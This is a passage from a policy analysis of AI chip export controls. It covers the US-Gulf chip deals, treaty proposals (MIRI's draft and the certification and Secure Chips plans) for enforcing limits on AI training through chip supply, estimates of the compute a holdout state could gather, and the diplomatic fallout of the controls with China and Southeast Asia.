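| Text | Public | Main text public, some key documents secret | July 2026 rule public, detailed conditions secret |
| Most sensitive activity | No enrichment or reprocessing | Study of an American-run enrichment plant | No known limit on training |
| Inspectors | IAEA, with wider access across the country | IAEA, with extra access at joint sites only | BIS, with help from American companies |
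| Role of Congress | Can block the agreement | Can block the agreement | No approval needed |

The UAE's 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States lets it ask for talks on equally favourable terms if the United States gives a better deal to another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. A concession to Saudi Arabia on enrichment could therefore weaken the UAE's promise not to enrich uranium. Chip buyers will probably compare their terms too, whether or not their contracts give them a similar right, and an exception for one buyer would be hard to deny to the next.

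Saudi Arabia could hold out for better nuclear terms because Russia, China and South Korea also sell reactors. Chip buyers have fewer choices as long as Huawei cannot meet demand in China, so the United States has more leverage to set conditions on chips than on reactors. It has used that leverage mainly to counter China and attract investment.

### Whether chips could buy limits on training

In principle, the United States could add limits on training to the next licence. G42 has already changed suppliers and may have to become an American company to keep its approval. Requiring it to report large training runs would be much less intrusive than either. A data centre operator that checks its customers' identities already knows who rents thousands of chips. It could also report how long each customer used them, which would let inspectors estimate an upper limit on the computation in a training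 run.

A stricter limit might be made acceptable in the same way as the UAE's promise not to enrich uranium. The UAE could make that promise because it could buy nuclear fuel from others. A government might similarly agree not to train models above a set size if it could count on using the best foreign models and would lose little by giving up its own. Its agreement would be easier to obtain before it had a large research industry.

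But the UAE wants to develop AI. Its research institutes have published several families of language models, and G42 wants to sell AI services abroad. G42 also signed voluntary safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 and later published its own framework for testing dangerous abilities. A duty to test for safety therefore looks easier to negotiate than a cap, because G42 has already accepted the idea of testing. The assurance agreement with Microsoft also covers responsible AI, although it is not known to require any particular test.

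A cap would also raise a question of fairness. The NPT recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state, but no treaty gives it a special right to train large models. The Emirati government could reasonably ask why it should accept a limit that OpenAI does not face in Texas. OpenAI will also be the main user of Stargate UAE, so a cap there would restrict an American company, which might move its largest training runs back to the United States. Limits on the Gulf would be much easier to justify if the supplier's own companies accepted them too.

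Checking a training limit would be harder than checking a ban on enrichment. An enrichment plant needs special equipment and can leave detectable traces of uranium, whereas a forbidden training run can use the same chips, building and electricity as permitted work. Inspectors would need to see the operator's records and perhaps its software, but the known conditions of the Gulf deals focus on who can access the chips.

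### The case that the deals extend American rules

Supporters see the deals as a way to spread American security standards before China can offer an alternative. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argues that putting the standards into formal rules encourages emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese. G42's break with China supports his argument, as does the Qatar deal, which repeats the main conditions. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (November 2026) reported that Israel, the UAE and Qatar were deepening their cooperation with Washington.

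BIS also praises the UAE's own export controls. The Khan network once operated through Dubai, so effective enforcement there would benefit every supplier. But BIS has an interest in describing the UAE's system favourably, because it used that system to justify the July rule.

American companies will operate many of the chips. They can refuse customers, keep their model weights encrypted and shut down their software if the host country breaks its promises. Canada had less control over the research reactor it gave India as foreign aid. Indian staff ran the reactor, which produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test.

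### Leverage after delivery

Critics worry that the host governments could gain the advantage once the chips are in place. A nuclear reactor needs new fuel every year or two, so a fuel supplier keeps some influence for as long as the reactor runs. A chip needs only electricity, cooling and occasional repairs. The American companies' control also depends on the Emirati government. In a crisis, its police could seize a building in Abu Dhabi, even if the software inside stopped working.

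If Stargate UAE filled its full gigawatt with Blackwell chips at 1.8 kilowatts each, it would hold about 550,000 of them, equivalent to nearly 1.4 million H100s. A 100-day training run on all of them at 30 per cent of their theoretical speed would use about 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 36 times the threshold for controlled model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule. If the UAE stayed outside an AI agreement that set a ceiling near that threshold, stopping new deliveries then would not prevent it from exceeding the ceiling.

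A cut-off would still hurt the UAE's business. If the largest AI data centre keeps doubling in size every seven months, a cluster that matches today's largest would be only an eighth the size of the largest in 21 months, and its customers would go elsewhere. The threat of a cut-off should therefore work well on a government that wants to lead a competitive industry, but poorly on one that only wants enough computing power to cross a fixed danger threshold, especially as better methods reduce the amount needed.

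Leverage is more likely to come from ordinary bargaining. Once OpenAI, Microsoft and others serve customers from Abu Dhabi, they will have reason to oppose any measure that interrupts their work. Such a measure would also put at risk Emirati investment in the United States and military cooperation against Iran. These risks make a threat to cut off supply less credible, and they will grow as the campus expands. The United States had the most influence before the first large shipments, when it could have asked for limits on training but is not known to have done so. It can still ask before the campus grows from its first 200 megawatts to 5 gigawatts, but in July it removed the licence requirement for the main buyers in the UAE without publishing any limit on how many chips they may have.

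## Proposals to enforce an AI agreement through chip supply

The Gulf deals made access to chips conditional on security rules and investment. Several groups of researchers have proposed making it conditional on how a country regulates AI, so that a government that refused to limit dangerous training would lose access to the chips needed for it. How well this could work depends heavily on the size of the training runs that an agreement has to prevent. A control that kept most non-parties from a run of 10^26 FLOP would do little to stop one of 10^24.

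### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country might have to require licences for:

- training and releasing models above a set size, for example 10^24 FLOP
- companies that use more than a set amount of computing power for training
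- data centres with more than a set number of AI chips, for example 1,000

Licensed data centres would account for every chip they bought, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who trained frontier models. National regulators would inspect the companies, keeping technical secrets within the country, but a small country could ask the organisation to carry out its inspections. The plan does not cover AI that a government builds for its armed forces or intelligence services, so a defence ministry could train a model of any size without its country losing the certificate.

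Certified countries would refuse to sell chips to uncertified ones, or to buy goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country. Aviation works similarly. A UN agency audits each government's oversight of air safety, and the United States can ban a country's airlines if that oversight falls short.

Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. Each country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law, and one that stopped applying them could lose its certificate. Governments would then have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules, rather than to enforce them as is usual. The threat of restrictions would also be more credible, because a member tempted by a profitable sale would be risking its trade with all the others.

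The import ban would be hard to apply to ordinary goods. If an engineer designs a gearbox with the help of an uncertified model, inspectors cannot tell from the gearbox. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced the same difficulty with electronics cleaned with CFCs and gave up. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products. A ban on AI services sold from uncertified countries looks more practical, since customs officers would not have to work out how a product was made.

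### A treaty led by the United States and China

The certification plan would let licensed companies keep building larger models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, expects superhuman AI built with current methods to cause human extinction, and a team there wants to stop companies from building larger models. The team's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

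The United States and China would make up the executive council, and each would have a veto. They could admit other states later, including those with special leverage over AI development. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, every party would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it.

The parties would normally approve chip sales to one another and refuse them to non-parties. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's consent even between parties, because a factory can make chips for many years. Non-parties would also need authorisation to buy ordinary processors made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including those in phones and many cars. The draft could therefore put pressure on a country's whole electronics industry, though it gives no estimate of how often the parties would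 refuse.

In return for joining, a party could own AI chips, run existing models on them and train small ones, all under inspection. MIRI adds that poorer members should get technical help and access to the coalition's own clusters. However, the draft lets non-parties rent monitored chips in party countries, so a state that only wanted to use AI could get most of these benefits without joining. The parties could withdraw this access too.

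If a state seemed to be developing superintelligence anyway, the parties could take "protective actions". They would normally start with sanctions and visa bans, and could go on to cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. However, a treaty cannot make an attack on a non-party lawful. One party could act alone on credible evidence, and the council would review the action afterwards. A party that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines during that time.

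### The Secure Chips Agreement and related plans

Belfield (2025) models his proposal on the nuclear system. National regulators would oversee frontier AI, an International AI Agency would check their work, and a Secure Chips Agreement would stop countries without a certified system from importing advanced chips. The agreement would build on existing American export controls and add a stated condition that a country could meet to obtain chips, which those controls lack.

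Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint public-private project. This could make it harder to win support for the chip agreement. If certified outsiders could not train models as large as the project's, they would have the same complaint about unequal treatment that many countries have about the NPT.

The research institute LawAI describes a bargain that might answer part of this complaint. Members would regulate their own developers and use export controls on chips and cloud computing to keep non-members from undercutting them. They would also share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. Chatham House wants to combine limits on training with checks on who rents computing power and who uses the finished models. It warns that if countries do this separately, developers will exploit the gaps between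 their rules.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding limits on how many chips factories produce, a worldwide register of chips, and controls inside the chips. For example, a chip might stop working after a set number of operations, or whenever the supplier declined to renew its licence, which would make it much less useful to a smuggler.

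Nobody makes chips like this yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 technical methods for supervising AI hardware and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. It cites an estimate that reliable meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. By then, chip production may have spread to more countries. In the meantime, the MIRI draft relies on inspectors at each site and would require owners to switch off chips that the inspectors could not check. That is a reasonable stopgap for the parties, but inspectors would have no right to enter a non-party country.

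### How many chips a holdout needs

An H100 running at about 40 per cent of its theoretical speed completes 4 × 10^14 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A training run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, such as 1,000 chips running for 29 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes a hundred times as many chip-days.

| Size of training run | H100s to finish in 29 days | H100s to finish in 100 days | H100s to finish in a year |
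|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 290 | 79 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 2,900 | 790 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 29,000 | 7,900 |

These figures may be too high. The MIRI team assumes that developers would use 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster, and run the chips at half their theoretical speed. On those assumptions, 1,000 H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in less than 12 days.

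The two clusters that could finish in 29 days differ greatly in how easy they are to buy and hide. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million and 100,000 cost about $3.1 billion. Six racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, using about 0.7 megawatts, could replace the smaller cluster. Replacing the larger one would take more than 550 racks and about 72 megawatts. According to the MIRI draft, intelligence services could probably find clusters of 10,000 H100s, but it is uncertain whether they could find clusters of 1,000.

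Nvidia is making 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If 1 per cent of them escaped control, holdouts would get 230,000, enough for two runs of 10^26 FLOP or 230 runs of 10^24 FLOP in a month. To keep the total that escaped below 1,000, about the number needed for one 10^24 run in a month, suppliers could lose no more than one in 23,000. To keep it below 100,000, about the number needed for one 10^26 run, they could lose no more than one in 230. The highest estimate of smuggling into China is about 2 million H100-equivalents over several years, far above both limits.

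The total number of smuggled chips overstates the danger at the higher limit, because the chips go to many owners. Someone would have to gather 100,000 of them, connect them and find the electricity to run them. Having the chips scattered offers little protection at the lower limit, since one owner with six racks would have enough.

American rules allow much larger training runs than the MIRI draft would. The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders would have let one buyer import 1,700 H100s a year, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 17 days. Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese developer can still rent 750 H100s without a licence and reach 10^24 FLOP in 39 days.

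Supply controls could therefore enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP fairly well on countries that start with few chips, but could not reliably enforce 10^24. The MIRI team chose the lower figure because nobody knows how large a training run must be to be dangerous. It is below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. Such a cautious limit makes sense for parties that accept inspectors, but export controls cannot reliably enforce it on countries outside the treaty.

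Better training methods would make enforcement harder every year. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match today's run of 10^26 in a little over four years. The draft therefore bans research that would lead towards superintelligence, forbids parties' citizens to help with it abroad, and lets the treaty's technical body lower the limits immediately for a period of 30 days. But lower limits would bind only the parties, and non-parties could keep looking for better methods. If the limit fell to 10^23 FLOP, a holdout would need only 100 H100s to reach it in a month.

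### Existing stocks and chip wear

An embargo on new chips does not remove the chips a country already has. MIRI argues that these would wear out and become obsolete, so a non-party's useful stock would gradually shrink while the treaty covered a growing share of the world's hardware.

Chips that a country already owns when an embargo begins would wear out slowly. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s and a tenth of those still working fail each year. After ten years it would have about 35,000 left, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 83 days or one of 10^24 FLOP in 20 hours. The stock would take about 44 years to fall below 1,000 chips, or more than 11 years if a third failed each year.

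Obsolescence would hurt a company that had to compete with newer data centres, but an old chip can still add to the total FLOP of a forbidden run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes essentially this point. It says parties must find their existing chips as well as monitor new ones, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world total. The same reasoning weakens the reply that chips wear out.

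The draft deals better with chips in the parties' territory than with chips elsewhere. The parties would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within a hundred days. Monitoring the smallest covered clusters could take two years to begin. Officials would compare owners' declarations with sales records, electricity use and satellite images, and inspect suspicious sites. For non-parties, they would have the sales records and satellite images but no right to inspect.

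For this reason, MIRI considers it vital that every country with a very large number of chips join. It expects most of them to give in because they depend on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. That may be right, but the treaty would then rely on general economic pressure once controls on chip supply were no longer enough to enforce it.

Under MIRI's proposal, countries would build up to the full treaty in stages, beginning with hotlines and information exchanges. This would give a future holdout plenty of time to stockpile chips. Suppliers could reduce that risk by limiting sales to undecided countries during the talks.

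The notes to the draft on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies also suggest that the parties could stop making AI chips altogether if they could not track new chips or prevent smuggling. Smugglers would then have no new supply, but the parties would give up the chips' peaceful uses, and a non-party's existing stock would become more valuable.

### A small state refuses

Denying chips to a state with no large data centre and no chip industry could work almost at once, as the halt in server shipments to Southeast Asia suggested. If such a state refuses to join, the main risk is that a foreign developer might move there to escape the agreement's limits.

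Denying chips to non-parties would make it much less attractive for an AI developer to move to one, and a ban on importing AI services would take away most of the developer's customers. MIRI is more concerned about individual researchers moving. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful could help a small state considerably. MIRI proposes making frontier AI research illegal for the parties' citizens wherever they live, and paying former AI developers to do safer research. Even so, a state with skilled researchers but almost no chips would probably progress slowly.

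Small states may stay out because membership is expensive. MIRI expects the United States, China and other large economies to pay for most of the early monitoring, and the certification plan offers inspection as a service. Aviation provides a precedent for such help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, the UN's aviation agency sent experts from four countries to train Kyrgyz officials, which helped the country correct a serious safety concern. Similar help could do more than the threat of an embargo to persuade a government that doesn't want to build frontier AI to join.

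A small state that already has a large data centre is a much harder case. The 35,000 chips in G42's first licence, for example, have the computing power of about 87,500 H100s and could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in eight hours and one of 10^26 FLOP in 33 days. Sanctions could not take effect within eight hours and might not within 33 days. The Secure Chips Agreement would apply pressure earlier, by requiring certification before chips are imported.

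### China refuses

China cannot buy the best American chips now, so threatening to withhold them under an agreement would add little pressure. China also makes enough of its own chips to exceed both limits. Huawei's Horinger site alone could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days, or 71 days if its chips ran only half as efficiently as H100s.

Tighter controls on machines and memory could hold back China's growth for several years, which would be valuable if the danger lay well above 10^26 FLOP, but the controls could not enforce the limits in these plans. A ban on importing Chinese AI services would also not cover the many Chinese models that anyone can download for free.

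The MIRI draft avoids this problem by making China a founder. It estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, the next competitor might need a couple of years. In the bargain with China, each country would therefore mainly be giving up the race in return for proof that the other had done the same.

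Chip supply could still make the agreement more attractive to China. As a party, China could normally expect approval to buy advanced chips. The United States could still block China's purchases of lithography machines, but China could also block purchases by American allies, because the council must agree to every transfer of chipmaking equipment. On a literal reading, the draft would let China stop ASML from selling a machine to TSMC. Beijing might value that veto more than the chips, and the US Congress would probably resist giving China so much power over American allies.

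China's membership would also help control the supply of chips to countries outside the agreement. MIRI argues that if China, the United States and its close allies all took part, no outside country could realistically make state-of-the-art AI hardware. If China stayed out, small holdouts might be able to buy from Huawei once it had chips to spare, probably later in the decade.

The MIRI team acknowledges that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such a treaty, but argues that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger. Chip controls cannot change their minds. If leaders did come to see the danger, the two governments would have their own reasons to stop, and chip controls would mostly help them deal with third countries.

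### The United States refuses

Belfield's plan and the MIRI draft both depend on American leadership, and neither is designed to work if the United States refuses to take part. Trager and colleagues come closest to discussing that case. They warn that if a key state left a system that made enforcement a condition of certification, others might follow until the system weakened or collapsed. The joining model leads to a similar conclusion, since small states have little reason to stay in a trading bloc that excludes their largest partner.

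The other suppliers could, however, seriously harm the United States without a large coalition. Nvidia needs both Taiwan's factories and South Korea's memory chips, so either government could disrupt American supply alone. Japan supplies equipment and materials that chip factories need. A Dutch ban on exports of chipmaking machines would take effect more slowly, because factories could keep using their existing machines as long as they could maintain them.

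Even a complete embargo would come too late to enforce the proposed limits. SpaceX's Colossus 2, with the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two and a half days. An embargo would slow the growth of US computing power, so it could help enforce a much higher limit. It would also push the United States to expand its own chip production, starting with the memory maker Micron, TSMC's factories in Arizona, and Intel, which already has extreme-ultraviolet machines.

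The suppliers would struggle to make the threat credible. TSMC gets about three-quarters of its revenue from North American customers. Chip designers and factories in all four places use American software and machines, and ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so the American government could halt their production in return. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also rely on the United States for protection against China or North Korea. A government would have to fear American AI more than losing that protection, and none has suggested that it does.

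As a more modest measure, the four governments could jointly require all buyers of new chips to report large training runs as a condition of supply. American companies might accept this to avoid delays, as Microsoft accepted the Diffusion Rule's security standards while opposing its caps. Companies could not avoid the rule by switching suppliers as long as the governments kept to the same terms. The United States might still treat the rule as a hostile act, and the first government to propose it would take most of the blame.

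Customers may have more influence than suppliers. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, observed that traditional American partners increasingly worried about depending on American technology, which could lead them to buy computing power elsewhere. If the European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea admitted AI services only from certified countries, American developers could lose some of their richest markets. They might then lobby for certification, as the American chemical industry lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The restriction would also badly hurt the customers, because their own companies would lose access to most of the best models until the United States joined.

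## Diplomatic cost of the chip controls

China has responded to American technology controls by restricting exports of metals that other countries need, and the United States has suspended one of its rules to get those restrictions lifted. The countries that BIS regards as transit countries responded much more mildly to the November 2026 rule on rented computing. American and Chinese leaders kept agreeing on small steps in AI safety while the controls tightened.

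### Rare earths and the affiliates rule

The Entity List, the American export blacklist, restricts listed companies but often not their subsidiaries, which are legally separate. On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule to close this gap. The bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that the restrictions would automatically cover any firm at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. BIS would add their stakes together, so a firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another would be covered.

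China responded on 9 October with its broadest controls yet on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. China also restricted lithium-battery technology and some industrial diamonds, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the controls applied for the first time to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American law applies to chips made in Taiwan. A Japanese company could have needed a Chinese licence to export a $10 magnet with one cent's worth of Chinese terbium. China also said it would examine licence applications case by case for materials used to make advanced chips.

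The threat was serious because China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China had begun requiring licences to export seven of these metals. The next month, Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it could not get enough rare-earth magnets.

The two governments agreed on a truce within weeks, in talks in Kuala Lumpur and then at a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping in South Korea. China paused the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule for the same period, starting on 10 November. The United States kept its chip controls, and China kept the April licences, which cover dysprosium and terbium, two metals needed for the strongest magnets.

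By BIS's figures, the United States gave up little, because the suspension would spare exporters only 245 licence applications in a year, though some companies would have given up sales rather than apply. It is more worrying for anyone who wants to enforce an agreement by controlling supply that a target with its own chokepoint got the supplier to suspend an enforcement measure in six weeks.

Retaliation also hurt countries that had not written the affiliates rule. On the day BIS published it, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared the company's Chinese owner would move technology and production out of Europe. The owner was on the Entity List, so the rule would have covered Nexperia. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged most of its chips. The chips were cheap and simple, but carmakers on several continents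 ran short of them, and Honda had to cut production. The dispute, which was partly about American law, set China against the Netherlands, one of the four governments whose cooperation matters most for controlling advanced chips.

### What happened to the truce in November 2026

Both suspensions were due to end in the second week of November 2026, and the affiliates rule would then have taken effect again automatically. On 9 November China extended its suspension of the October rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the US suspension to the same date.

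These were part of a larger exchange that the two governments had agreed on in September. Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that China also extended its suspension of a 24 per cent tariff, special port fees and measures against 27 American organisations. The United States kept 178 exemptions from its tariffs on Chinese goods and continued to suspend its measures against Chinese shipping. A two-month extension lets each side threaten the other again very soon, so it reassures business less than the original one-year suspension did.

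A week later BIS announced the rule on rented computing. China's commerce ministry replied on 17 November that it would take countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and an attempt to apply American law abroad.

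China had apparently not carried out the threat by early December, although it could have retaliated for the new rule by letting the suspension of an earlier export ban expire. It had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, one day after the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory. As part of the truce, it suspended that ban until 27 November 2026. On 24 November it extended the suspension to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

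The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) explains that Beijing was waiting to see how strictly the United States enforced the rule, and that Xi wanted stable relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. Waiting also did China little harm. Data-centre operators with large Chinese tenants have until 17 February to obtain licences, so most of the damage to Chinese developers will come after the truce dates in January.

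China had retaliated earlier in the year despite the truce. In August it tightened controls on drone exports to the United States, barred six American organisations from dealing with Chinese ones and began a security review of imported printers and copiers. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) says these were a response to American restrictions on Chinese telecoms companies, drones, routers and other products. The ministry described its measures as "overall restrained".

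| Chinese measure | American action it followed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States, December 2024 | Controls on memory and chipmaking equipment | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | Higher tariffs | In force |
| Wider rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Affiliates rule | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
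| Limits on drone exports and other measures, August 2026 | Restrictions on Chinese telecoms companies and products | Took effect immediately |
| Threat of countermeasures, November 2026 | Rule on rented computing | None announced |

Only the first and last of these were direct responses to chip controls, so not all the disruption of 2025 can be attributed to those controls. The direct cost of the first was also modest. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, about 0.01 per cent. The rare-earth controls could have done far more harm, and China developed them in a wider trade conflict to which chip controls had contributed. If suppliers tried to enforce an AI agreement against China, they would have to expect it to use the strongest of these measures, even if it had first developed them in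 a different dispute.

### How the transit countries responded

China's foreign ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between China and other countries. The governments of those countries responded more cautiously, promising cooperation or further study. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) collected most of their replies the day after the announcement.

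| Government | What it said | What it had already done about smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | It did not condone evasion and was discussing the rule with American officials | Put the head of an Nvidia partner on trial |
| Malaysia | On 13 November, before the rule, that it was checking whether imported chips had left the country | Required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since July 2025 |
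| Indonesia | It was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the effects | Raided Megaspeed's Indonesian office during an inquiry requested by the FBI |
| Thailand | It was "prepared" and would examine companies, especially data centres, more closely | No comparable case reported by Ang |

Singapore's statement was the most detailed. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that two ministries were exploring how to give Singaporean companies "trusted access" to chips and promised to protect legitimate companies' supplies. This was partly a request for better terms, as Singapore accepted the American aim of preventing diversion but asked for an exemption for companies that could show they were not involved in it.

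Thailand came closest to promising a change in policy. Kirida Bhaopichitr, its vice minister for commerce, told CNBC that the country did not want to be a hub for moving American goods to China. A promise of closer scrutiny helps BIS, which has few inspectors, but is much weaker than a new law. Indonesia's help also began before the rule. When its officials raided Megaspeed's local office, they found racks missing their processors, which suggested that nobody had ever installed the chips there.

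Ang's survey covers only Southeast Asia, so it is not evidence of the Brazilian government's view. Relations between Brazil and the United States had already worsened in 2025, when Trump put a 50 per cent tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly because Brazil was prosecuting his ally Jair Bolsonaro. After that, the Brazilian government could easily see a chip licence as another means of political pressure.

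The mild replies are weak evidence that the rule caused no resentment. All these governments depend on American chips and were hoping for licences, so they had reason to be polite. Developing countries have complained for decades that a few rich nuclear suppliers decide what everyone else may buy. None of the four Southeast Asian governments publicly made the same complaint about chips, but they might later if BIS refused many applications or continued to exempt American cloud companies while making local ones wait.

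### Chinese chips and national computing

Commentators expected more trouble than the governments admitted to. Two business consultants, Okun and Viterale (2026), argue in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that companies in Singapore and Malaysia, which have tried to work with both American and Chinese technology, will find this increasingly difficult. Their prediction is about companies, and it may be right even if no government chooses a side.

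None of the official replies Ang collected announced a move to Chinese chips, though Malaysia had come close to announcing one before the rule. In May 2025 a deputy minister said the country would use Huawei's Ascend chips in a national AI system, with 3,000 in place by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later, and the trade ministry described the project as a private company's initiative. The episode suggests that Malaysia was interested in a second supplier but worried about the American reaction. Huawei shelved foreign sales in September 2026, which has made the choice largely theoretical.

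Chinese models are a more practical alternative because anyone can download them. AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme, had previously built its models for Southeast Asian languages on American ones, but in 2025 it based a new version on Alibaba's Qwen. It chose Qwen for technical reasons, including its handling of Asian languages, and not as a protest against export controls. But the choice shows how easily a close partner of the United States can adopt Chinese AI when it doesn't have to import hardware.

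National computing programmes could also reduce dependence on American companies, but they do much less to reduce dependence on the American government. In 2024 Brazil announced a plan to spend about 23 billion reais on AI over four years, including a powerful public supercomputer. If the supercomputer uses Nvidia chips, Brazil will need an American licence to expand it, regardless of who owns the facility. These programmes therefore protect a country if a foreign cloud company cuts off its service, but not if BIS refuses a licence.

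Chatham House sees the growth of such programmes as a response to American unpredictability, and advises middle powers to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control. Most of the programmes began before November 2026 and have other purposes, such as supporting local languages and industry. The rule gives governments another reason to continue them, but any shift away from American suppliers would take years to appear in chip purchases.

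### The AI safety talks

At a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, American and Chinese leaders agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. These commitments suggest that the chip controls had not badly damaged cooperation on AI safety, since the first signs of such damage should have been cancelled meetings or withdrawn offers. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

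The second commitment came on 19 November in Shenzhen, three days after BIS announced the rule on rented computing. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that competition over AI would not affect this agreement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes an hour-long meeting with a notably warm tone. Xi spoke of managing differences, and Trump said the two countries would never have a problem while he and Xi were in charge.

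Controls and talks had coexisted before. In October 2023 BIS tightened its chip limits, and four weeks later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to begin talks on AI. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two leaders agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and about two weeks later the United States restricted sales of memory chips.

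This record best fits the view that the controls hardly affected the talks. China does sometimes break off security talks to punish the United States, as it did in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. It could have refused to discuss AI in Shenzhen in protest at the chip controls, but it seems to have valued the discussion, or good relations with Trump, more than the protest.

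The Shenzhen meeting is a weak test, however. Officials had probably prepared the agreement before BIS announced its rule, and three days left very little time to change course. Both leaders also wanted the meeting to go well. They gave up little by making the commitment, since it did not limit model training or require either country to admit inspectors. Bessent's account does not specify how much human involvement would count or how either side could check.

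The controls plausibly hindered a more ambitious agreement. China's commerce ministry said that the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and a government that believes this will be less willing to show inspectors its data centres. It may also suspect that a proposed limit on training is another way to keep it behind. Bessent gave it reason to when he argued, in the same interview, that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls and that the two sides might start with easier subjects to build trust. But nobody can say whether China would have accepted inspections without the controls, since it has other reasons to refuse them, including military secrecy.

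There is less evidence that pressure helped. Supporters could argue that China takes safety talks more seriously because it is behind, or that the United States feels secure enough to talk because it is ahead. But neither government has described the incident channel as part of an exchange for chips. The channel came after the United States loosened its limits on the H200, while the Shenzhen commitment came just after the United States tightened its rules on rentals. If pressure were producing the agreements, they should follow it more closely.

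The controls may harm the talks more if the truce fails. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' warnings that the chip rules, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the rare-earth and affiliates suspensions end. If either government let the suspensions lapse and China then stopped using the incident channel, that would be much stronger evidence that the controls had harmed diplomacy than anything that happened in November.

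### Chips as a bargaining tool

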